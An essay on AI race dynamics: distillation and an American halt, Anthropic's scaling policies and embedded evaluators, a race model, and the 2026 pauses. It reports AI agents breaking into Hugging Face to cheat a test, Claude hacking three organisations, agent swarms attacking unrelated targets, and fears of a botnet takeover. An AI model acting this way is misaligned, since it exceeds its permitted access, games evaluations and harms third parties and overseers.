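If the American leaders stop, Chinese labs close the gap by a month every month, provided their progress doesn't depend on the Americans. If half of that progress comes from following the leaders and ends as soon as they stop, the gap closes by half a month every month.

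| Time since the halt began | Chinese lag if they owe the leaders nothing | Chinese lag if they owe the leaders half their progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Chinese labs draw level | After 7 months | After 14 months |

Under both assumptions, the halt delays the world's most advanced AI by the full six months, because nobody has caught up when the American labs restart. The assumptions matter more for a longer halt. If the Americans stopped for a year and Chinese progress didn't depend on them at all, Chinese labs would take the lead after seven months, as Amodei's rule predicts. If half of Chinese progress depended on the American labs, the Chinese labs would still be a month behind at the end of the year.

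They also differ in how safe the Americans would feel after six months. A one-month lead would alarm most people in Washington, and a four-month lead might too. Qian asked several people there how large a lead would have to be to permit a slowdown, and none had a clear answer.

Half speed is a simplification, because the Institute for Progress estimated how far distillation has carried Chinese labs, not how fast they would move without new American models. If their own resources would have put them 13 months behind, they would need 13 months to catch up with the halted American labs on those resources alone. Six months into the halt, they would be seven months behind, where distillation has already put them, so they might gain almost nothing in that time. But they could also keep distilling the American models still on sale. That might keep them close to full speed at first, though the benefit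 would shrink as they approached the level of those models.

ChinaTalk considers two policies milder than a complete halt. In one, the government limits the labs' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. Because capability rises with each doubling of computing power, American labs that gave up half of theirs would lose only about three months of their 13-month lead, by the Institute's estimate. In the other, labs keep building but hold each new model for another six months before release. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new outputs to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change. The author expects limits on computing power to shrink the American lead without eliminating it, and concludes that America could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

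### When one American lab stops alone

This argument is much weaker for a lab that stops by itself. Suppose lab A leads, with lab B two months behind it and Chinese labs seven months behind it. Lab A stops for six months. Lab B catches up after two months and continues, so the most advanced AI arrives at most two months late. When lab A restarts, lab B is four months ahead of it.

The Chinese labs have been able to learn from lab B's new models the whole time, so they remain five months behind lab B, which puts them one month behind lab A. They would have ended up in the same position if they had not depended on American labs at all. Their dependence slows them only if all the labs they could follow stop at the same time.

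American labs also learn from one another, so lab B might slow down a little without lab A's work to learn from. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. If lab B owed half its progress to lab A, it would need four months to catch up instead of two. But OpenAI reached the level of Mythos largely on its own, and lab B might speed up by hiring some of lab A's staff or winning its customers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's own six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

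The two-month gap is an assumption based on the Mythos case. A lab with a longer lead over its nearest rival would cause a longer delay by stopping, but it would also have a stronger commercial reason to continue.

### Reasons for doubt

Chinese labs may owe more of their progress to their own efficiency than these estimates allow. DeepSeek invented techniques that other labs adopted, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a well-known ranking of programming models within hours of its July release, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In the week GLM-5.5 was reported late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. Z.ai says the model's design lets it perform as well with 750 billion parameters as it otherwise would with two or three trillion. If such gains are large, following the American leaders explains less of China's progress, and a halt would slow Chinese labs less.

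Ho accepts that shortages push Chinese labs to be more efficient but doubts that they find better methods faster than their richer rivals. Testing a new method takes computing power, which the American labs have, and the biggest recent advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. American labs can also copy Chinese methods, especially when those labs publish their models. An efficiency gain that both sides adopt leaves the ratio between them unchanged. This is a good reply about methods, but it doesn't cover engineering skill that a lab keeps to itself.

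The estimate of distillation's effect is less well supported. Ho calls the evidence patchy and concludes only that distillation may let a follower use several times less computing power. The open model Olmo 3 beat similar models after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one of several techniques used. By the Institute's conversion, a twofold saving in computing power would be worth about three months and a sixfold saving about eight. The Institute's figure of 6.5 months is a reasonable guess within that range. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

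Estimates of the American advantage in computing power also vary. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten times and estimated that this gave a lead of one to two years. The same ratio gives about 11 months by the Institute's conversion. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* uses a ratio of five, which would give about seven and a half months and leave little of the catching up to be explained by distillation. The estimates differ partly because one compares whole countries and the other compares leading labs, and both countries divide their chips among many companies.

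A halt would also have to stop leaks that don't depend on new research. Resellers would go on selling access to existing models, researchers would still change jobs, and a stolen model would be as useful as before. American labs would probably begin the halt with finished models they had not yet released. If they released these during the halt to keep their customers, Chinese labs could train on the outputs of new American models for several more months.

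Growth in Chinese chip production matters more for a long halt than a short one. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will still provide about two-thirds of China's supply at the end of 2027. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could fit Chinese-made memory to only about 16% of its AI chips this year. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

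Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is much less sure about what happens after that. A six-month halt beginning now would end before Chinese factories could change the balance. A halt of several years might not, and it would give Chinese labs time to replace much of what they now take from the Americans.

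## Anthropic's founding and the spread of its safety rules

Anthropic's founders thought that starting another lab would change a great deal, even though rivals soon make up the difference when one American lab stops alone. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. They expected powerful AI to arrive with or without them, and hoped to influence how carefully other companies built it and what rules governments made for it.

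### The case for joining in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that declining to build AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast is reckless. He presents Anthropic as a middle way, a company that would build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety.

Part of the case is about research. In its March 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability, so people who never work with such models can't study those problems. Training these models is expensive, so a company that does it has to sell products. Amodei now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He calls today's models "an almost endless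 gold mine of insight".

That is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models. It is a weaker reason to found a frontier lab, because METR and another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, have done influential safety work on models that other companies built. But these evaluators see only what the owners let them see, a restriction Anthropic's own researchers don't have.

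The "race to the top" is the part of the case about rivals. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes and to match practices that attract good staff. He also expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve outside scrutiny of the whole industry. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore have had some of this influence from second or third place, so only the extra influence from leading can justify how much its lead speeds up the field.

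Anthropic also wanted to influence policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures. He now wants to require outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and to let the government block a release. A company that already runs a safety test is more persuasive than a campaigner when it says the test is affordable. DuPont had a similar kind of influence over the ozone treaty.

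### How the scaling policy spread

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) recalled in February that it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic says rules of this kind should be "exportable".

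Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework scored each model's risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored above "medium" with safeguards in place, and not to develop one further if it scored "critical". Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework defined levels of dangerous capability and matched safeguards to them.

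Four days after Google DeepMind published its safety framework, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write such frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds of their own. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts around the deadline. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

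The order of events and the shared if-then structure suggest copying, but the companies were also responding to some of the same people. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea and advised Anthropic on its policy. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, including their plans for what it called "responsible capability scaling". In October, less than a week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it would write such a policy. Google DeepMind later used the government's phrase to describe the discussion its framework drew on.

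Anthropic's policy gave other developers a finished example and probably made it harder for them to call such rules impractical. But a government was asking for these policies and METR was offering a template, so some other company would probably have published a similar framework by 2024.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic caused the spread of actual safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third safety level, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that some other companies have since built similar filters. OpenAI added stronger biological safeguards in July, when it released an agent that it could not be sure was safe. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but its models were reaching the same level of ability at about the same time, and its own framework required it to act.

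The evidence that Anthropic influenced SB 53 is mixed. The law requires practices that several labs had already adopted in voluntary frameworks, which must have made it easier to pass. But Anthropic endorsed the bill only three weeks before the governor signed it, too late to have shaped much of the text, and the governor had already commissioned an expert report that recommended transparency rules. Anthropic also helped soften a tougher bill, SB 1047. In 2024 it asked the bill's author to remove the state's power to sue developers for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. He agreed, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it despite the change.

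SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and does not require anyone to stop. To comply with it, Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this shows Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A company with two documents can revise the more ambitious one without changing its legal obligations.

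### The promise to admit outside evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

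Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access on the same day Amodei did. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but announced no policy.

The speed and the wording make it hard to believe that OpenAI reached this position independently. It's a much clearer case of copying than the 2023 frameworks. Still, OpenAI had its own reasons to act. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already let three outside researchers work on site for a total of six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The incident probably made OpenAI willing to make a commitment,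 and Amodei's essay determined the content.

The two companies have kept the promise to different degrees. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

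Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for that work, but the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab.

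OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four respected organisations but gave each a narrow task.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
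- METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI concedes is less than METR had proposed.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

OpenAI decides in advance which of its employees Apollo may talk to freely. The researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody from outside can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first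 task on Amodei's list.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within a day but had delivered only part of it nine weeks later. That part still gives outsiders more than they had in the summer, and no law required it.

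Access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. In a review that began before the September promise, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was at least free to disclose that this evidence had been redacted.

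### Job candidates as messengers

As evidence for the race to the top, Amodei reports that rivals become more interested in a practice once they hear from recruits that it drew them to Anthropic. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. The mechanism is plausible because experienced AI researchers are scarce and labs compete hard for them. Mowshowitz likes it but notes that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they were the deciding factor, so the rival may get an exaggerated idea of what recruits care about. He thinks the effect would usually still be good. A larger problem is that Amodei names no practice, rival or date, so nobody can compare his account with what the rivals did. Rivals can also become interested in a practice without adopting it, as OpenAI's evaluators have found.

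### What an extra competitor costs

Despite these benefits, another strong lab might make everyone less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out under what conditions this would happen.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, or how much they mind losing to one another.

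Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. That level is also the runner-up's chance of a safe victory, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking is better when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. Any safety level above Δ/*e* would therefore lose the leader the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

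In one example, a leader has a capability of 0.6, the runner-up has 0.4, and the enmity between them is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A third team then joins.

| Newcomer's capability | Lead of the best team over the next | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
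| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

A newcomer that starts behind the runner-up doesn't change the risk of disaster. One that starts just ahead of or just behind the leader raises the risk because it narrows the lead. A newcomer lowers the risk only if its lead over the old leader is larger than the old leader's lead over the runner-up. When nobody knows in advance how strong the newcomer will be, adding one raises the risk on average. With μ = 1 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster averages 42% with two teams and 53% with three.

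What the teams know also matters. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. With the same numbers, two teams would both be perfectly safe, and adding a third would raise the chance of disaster to 33%. But if μ were 1.5 or more, all three would be perfectly safe, so adding the third would not increase the risk. When skill varies widely between teams, a team gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger.

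An average newcomer can lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). A third team adds pressure to cut safety, but the best of three teams is also likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team chooses more safety. The second effect is larger when enmity is below one-seventh. With an enmity of 0.1 and μ = 1, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39% to 37.5%.

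Anthropic joined near the front, where a new team adds the most danger in the model. Anthropic's defenders can reply that every team in the model has the same enmity. A newcomer that would never cut safety to overtake puts no pressure on the leader, however close behind it is. But this holds only if the leader believes the newcomer would never do so, and Anthropic says openly that it needs to stay competitive.

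The model also leaves out shared research and norm-setting. If the newcomer at 0.5 published methods that halved how much safety slows every team, the leader could adopt twice as much safety as before, 0.4 rather than 0.2, for the same loss of speed. The chance of disaster would then fall from 80% back to 60%. Anthropic's contribution would have to be about that large just to cancel the effect of its presence.

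Teams could not pause in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but players can in a later two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In one outcome, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. Evaluators who could confirm what each lab was doing would help most in this case. In another outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard races, until the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. If that is right, a frontier lab could slow its rivals by publishing evidence of danger, even if they distrust its motives.

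### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics say that Anthropic advanced AI capabilities after promising not to. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes confronting Anthropic's staff over what he had taken to be such a promise. Many of the staff denied that the company had advanced capabilities. Another commenter maintains that Amodei told early investors Anthropic would not advance the frontier. No public document contains a binding promise of this kind, and in its 2023 statement on safety, the company promised only to be careful about speeding up AI progress.

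Anthropic's conduct supports the charge more than these recollections do. It held Claude back in 2022, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. In the fundraising presentation that leaked in 2023, Anthropic had told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Chinese developers have also trained models on a huge number of Claude's outputs, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had sold nothing.

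Rivals also copy Anthropic's products. In February 2025 it released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. OpenAI's tool came seven weeks after Claude Code, a shorter gap than the three months between the two companies' safety policies, so if timing is evidence of copying there, it is evidence here too. As with the safety policy, rivals might have acted anyway, since start-ups had been selling coding agents for about a year and all the labs could see the demand. But Amodei says AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so whatever made better coding tools arrive sooner probably made later models arrive sooner too.

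METR's finding that Anthropic was developing models about twice as fast as a year earlier is more ambiguous, because it measures one company's speed and OpenAI was advancing quickly too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic knows things that would speed up its rivals and is trying to keep them secret. Such secrets tend to leak, and rivals now know that the speed-up is possible.

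No one can measure how much Anthropic sped up the field. Its founders would have worked somewhere, probably at OpenAI, and might have sped up that company instead. OpenAI matched Mythos's hacking ability largely by itself. Anthropic's founding clearly added a second strong competitor to a market that OpenAI might otherwise have led more comfortably, and in the race model, a comfortable lead lets a developer take more safety precautions without falling behind.

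### Version 3 and the pause commitment

Anthropic dropped a smaller promise before it gave up its commitment to pause. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that version of the policy in 2024.

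Besides the argument about competitors, Anthropic cited its experience with the policy when it removed the pause commitment in version 3. Its tests could not clearly establish when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished. Anthropic found that such uncertain evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

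The highest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND judges that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, rather than nominally keeping its promise by defining the upper levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. GovAI notes that Anthropic moved one of RAND's demanding security levels to the industry list but did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months, outside review of some of them, and a published list of non-binding safety goals.

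In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, takes significant responsibility for the change. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it could not back out of, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

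Several commenters on his post thought this far too mild. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He argued that if Anthropic can change a commitment whenever its leaders no longer think pausing is a good idea, it has not committed to anything. Another wrote that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A defender of the change said that scaling policies were always supposed to work by leading to regulation, which had become extremely unlikely, so it made sense to aim for transparency instead.

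In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change openly, which he considers better than silently breaking the commitment later. But he thinks the company has given up hard limits and will now release a model whenever it is satisfied with its own arguments. He also reports that many outsiders were asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

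On this view, Anthropic stayed at the front to spread restraint, then gave up that restraint to keep its position. The history of the other frameworks partly supports the critics. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a rule about stopping, but in April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception, so OpenAI may have copied both the rule and the exception. The practices that lasted were testing models, publishing the results and adding filters, all of which a company can do while it continues to build.

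Anthropic can argue that it lost little influence by removing its pause commitment, because the commitment had never made another company stop. That is true up to 2026, but Anthropic never had to carry out the commitment in those years. The commitment also gave rivals some reason to believe that Anthropic would not cut safety to overtake them, and in the race model an extra competitor does no harm under that condition. The prospects for regulation also improved soon after Anthropic gave up on them. In June, four months after version 3, Amodei wrote that many policymakers were becoming more open to acting on AI.

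## Autumn 2026, from a resignation to a six-week delay

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, yet by the end of November it was delaying its next model. In the months between, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, more than a thousand employees of rival labs signed a joint letter, an Anthropic researcher resigned in public, and Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. These events came in quick succession, and some set off the next, but several had other causes.

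In a June essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic had said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It saw little point in going first, because a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. A week later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing such development,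 but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day and more than 1,300 by September. An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found 546 names from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). xAI was conspicuously absent. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

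The signatories accepted part of the replacement claim, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. But by signing together, they also gave some evidence that labs might be willing to stop if others did. The evidence was weak because only a few of the signatories decide what their companies build. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary, meaning that everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it. A lab that would pause only alongside its rivals needs to know that they are willing to do the same.

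The break-in probably did more to help the letter than to cause it. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating the text before they published it. The text concerns automated research and does not mention Hugging Face. The break-in did change some minds. The blogger thezvi had opposed forcing labs to slow down, but wrote after the incident that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models.

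An earlier appeal had achieved much less. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused. The 2026 letter came from inside the companies and asked for less. The day after it was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

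Two labs did stop some work on their own that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' behaviour, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The pauses were limited, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released.

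### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many of OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He was attacking Anthropic's belief about how a replacement would behave, and he called acting on it a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not make in its internal chats.

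Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, two senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

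Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to stop training them, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same motives and more skill could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

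The first of his three steps was to embed evaluators, whom Anthropic promised to admit. The others were joint limits on progress among companies in democracies and, eventually, an agreement that included China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published, but it probably did not change much of what he proposed. He gave two reasons, and neither was the resignation. Anthropic had already offered a conditional pause in June, and he had signed the July letter. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have settled a three-step plan and a commitment to admit outsiders in four days.

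Other events that week could also have prompted him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 6 September OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern". On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, the company revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This result was direct evidence for Amodei's point about speed.

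The Hugging Face break-in influenced nearly everyone involved. It came just before the letter and was half of Amodei's case. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon thought such "warning shots" had made agreements between American labs more viable. People can respond to the same event within days of one another without influencing one another. Coxon's clearest effect was on the public. Alberto credits him with making worries about AI mainstream and so giving Amodei's essay a receptive audience.

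### How rivals responded to the essay

Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei on the day he published, and Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also indicated support. Apart from Altman's promise to admit evaluators, these endorsements are weak evidence of Amodei's influence, because Altman had been talking about slowing down since July and public agreement did not commit the others to anything.

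Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until at least 2027, because of safety concerns. Safety may have been one of the reasons, but Amodei's essay cannot have caused the delay, because Nolan had reported three days before the essay that the share sale was slipping towards the following year. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) mentions Altman's statement alongside his reply to Amodei, which makes the delay look like part of the same response.

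OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers about unauthorised behaviour by the model. After a summer of break-ins, OpenAI had enough reason to do this without Amodei, though his essay may have made it easier for a company to admit that a finished model wasn't ready.

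### How governments responded

President Trump rejected the idea within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake America. Both made the replacement claim about countries, and neither addressed how much Chinese labs gain from following American ones.

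David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a different answer, telling Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also argued that they had a selfish reason to be careful, since a company could face enormous liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, a lab that slows down reduces its own liability risk even if no rival follows.

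The administration was divided. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible" and suggested that independent observers could be a model for the private sector, according to The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*. By late November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, by Amodei's account, recommended similar steps across the industry. It had also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The government rejected Amodei's slowdown but adopted something close to his first step, so his essay may well have had some influence on that decision. The essay had less influence on the hotline, since President Xi Jinping was already due in Washington that month with AI probably on the agenda, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

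In China, the essay may have done some harm. Amodei had asked for global cooperation while calling for restrictions on chips and models that would widen America's lead. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called this contradictory. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Global Times is a state newspaper that could be expected to object to export controls, but the two requests do conflict. Chinese labs have less reason to join a slowdown when a rival says openly that he wants them further behind.

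### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January, at least six weeks later than it otherwise would have in November. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to move more than 100 employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, after dozens had already moved from its training teams. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

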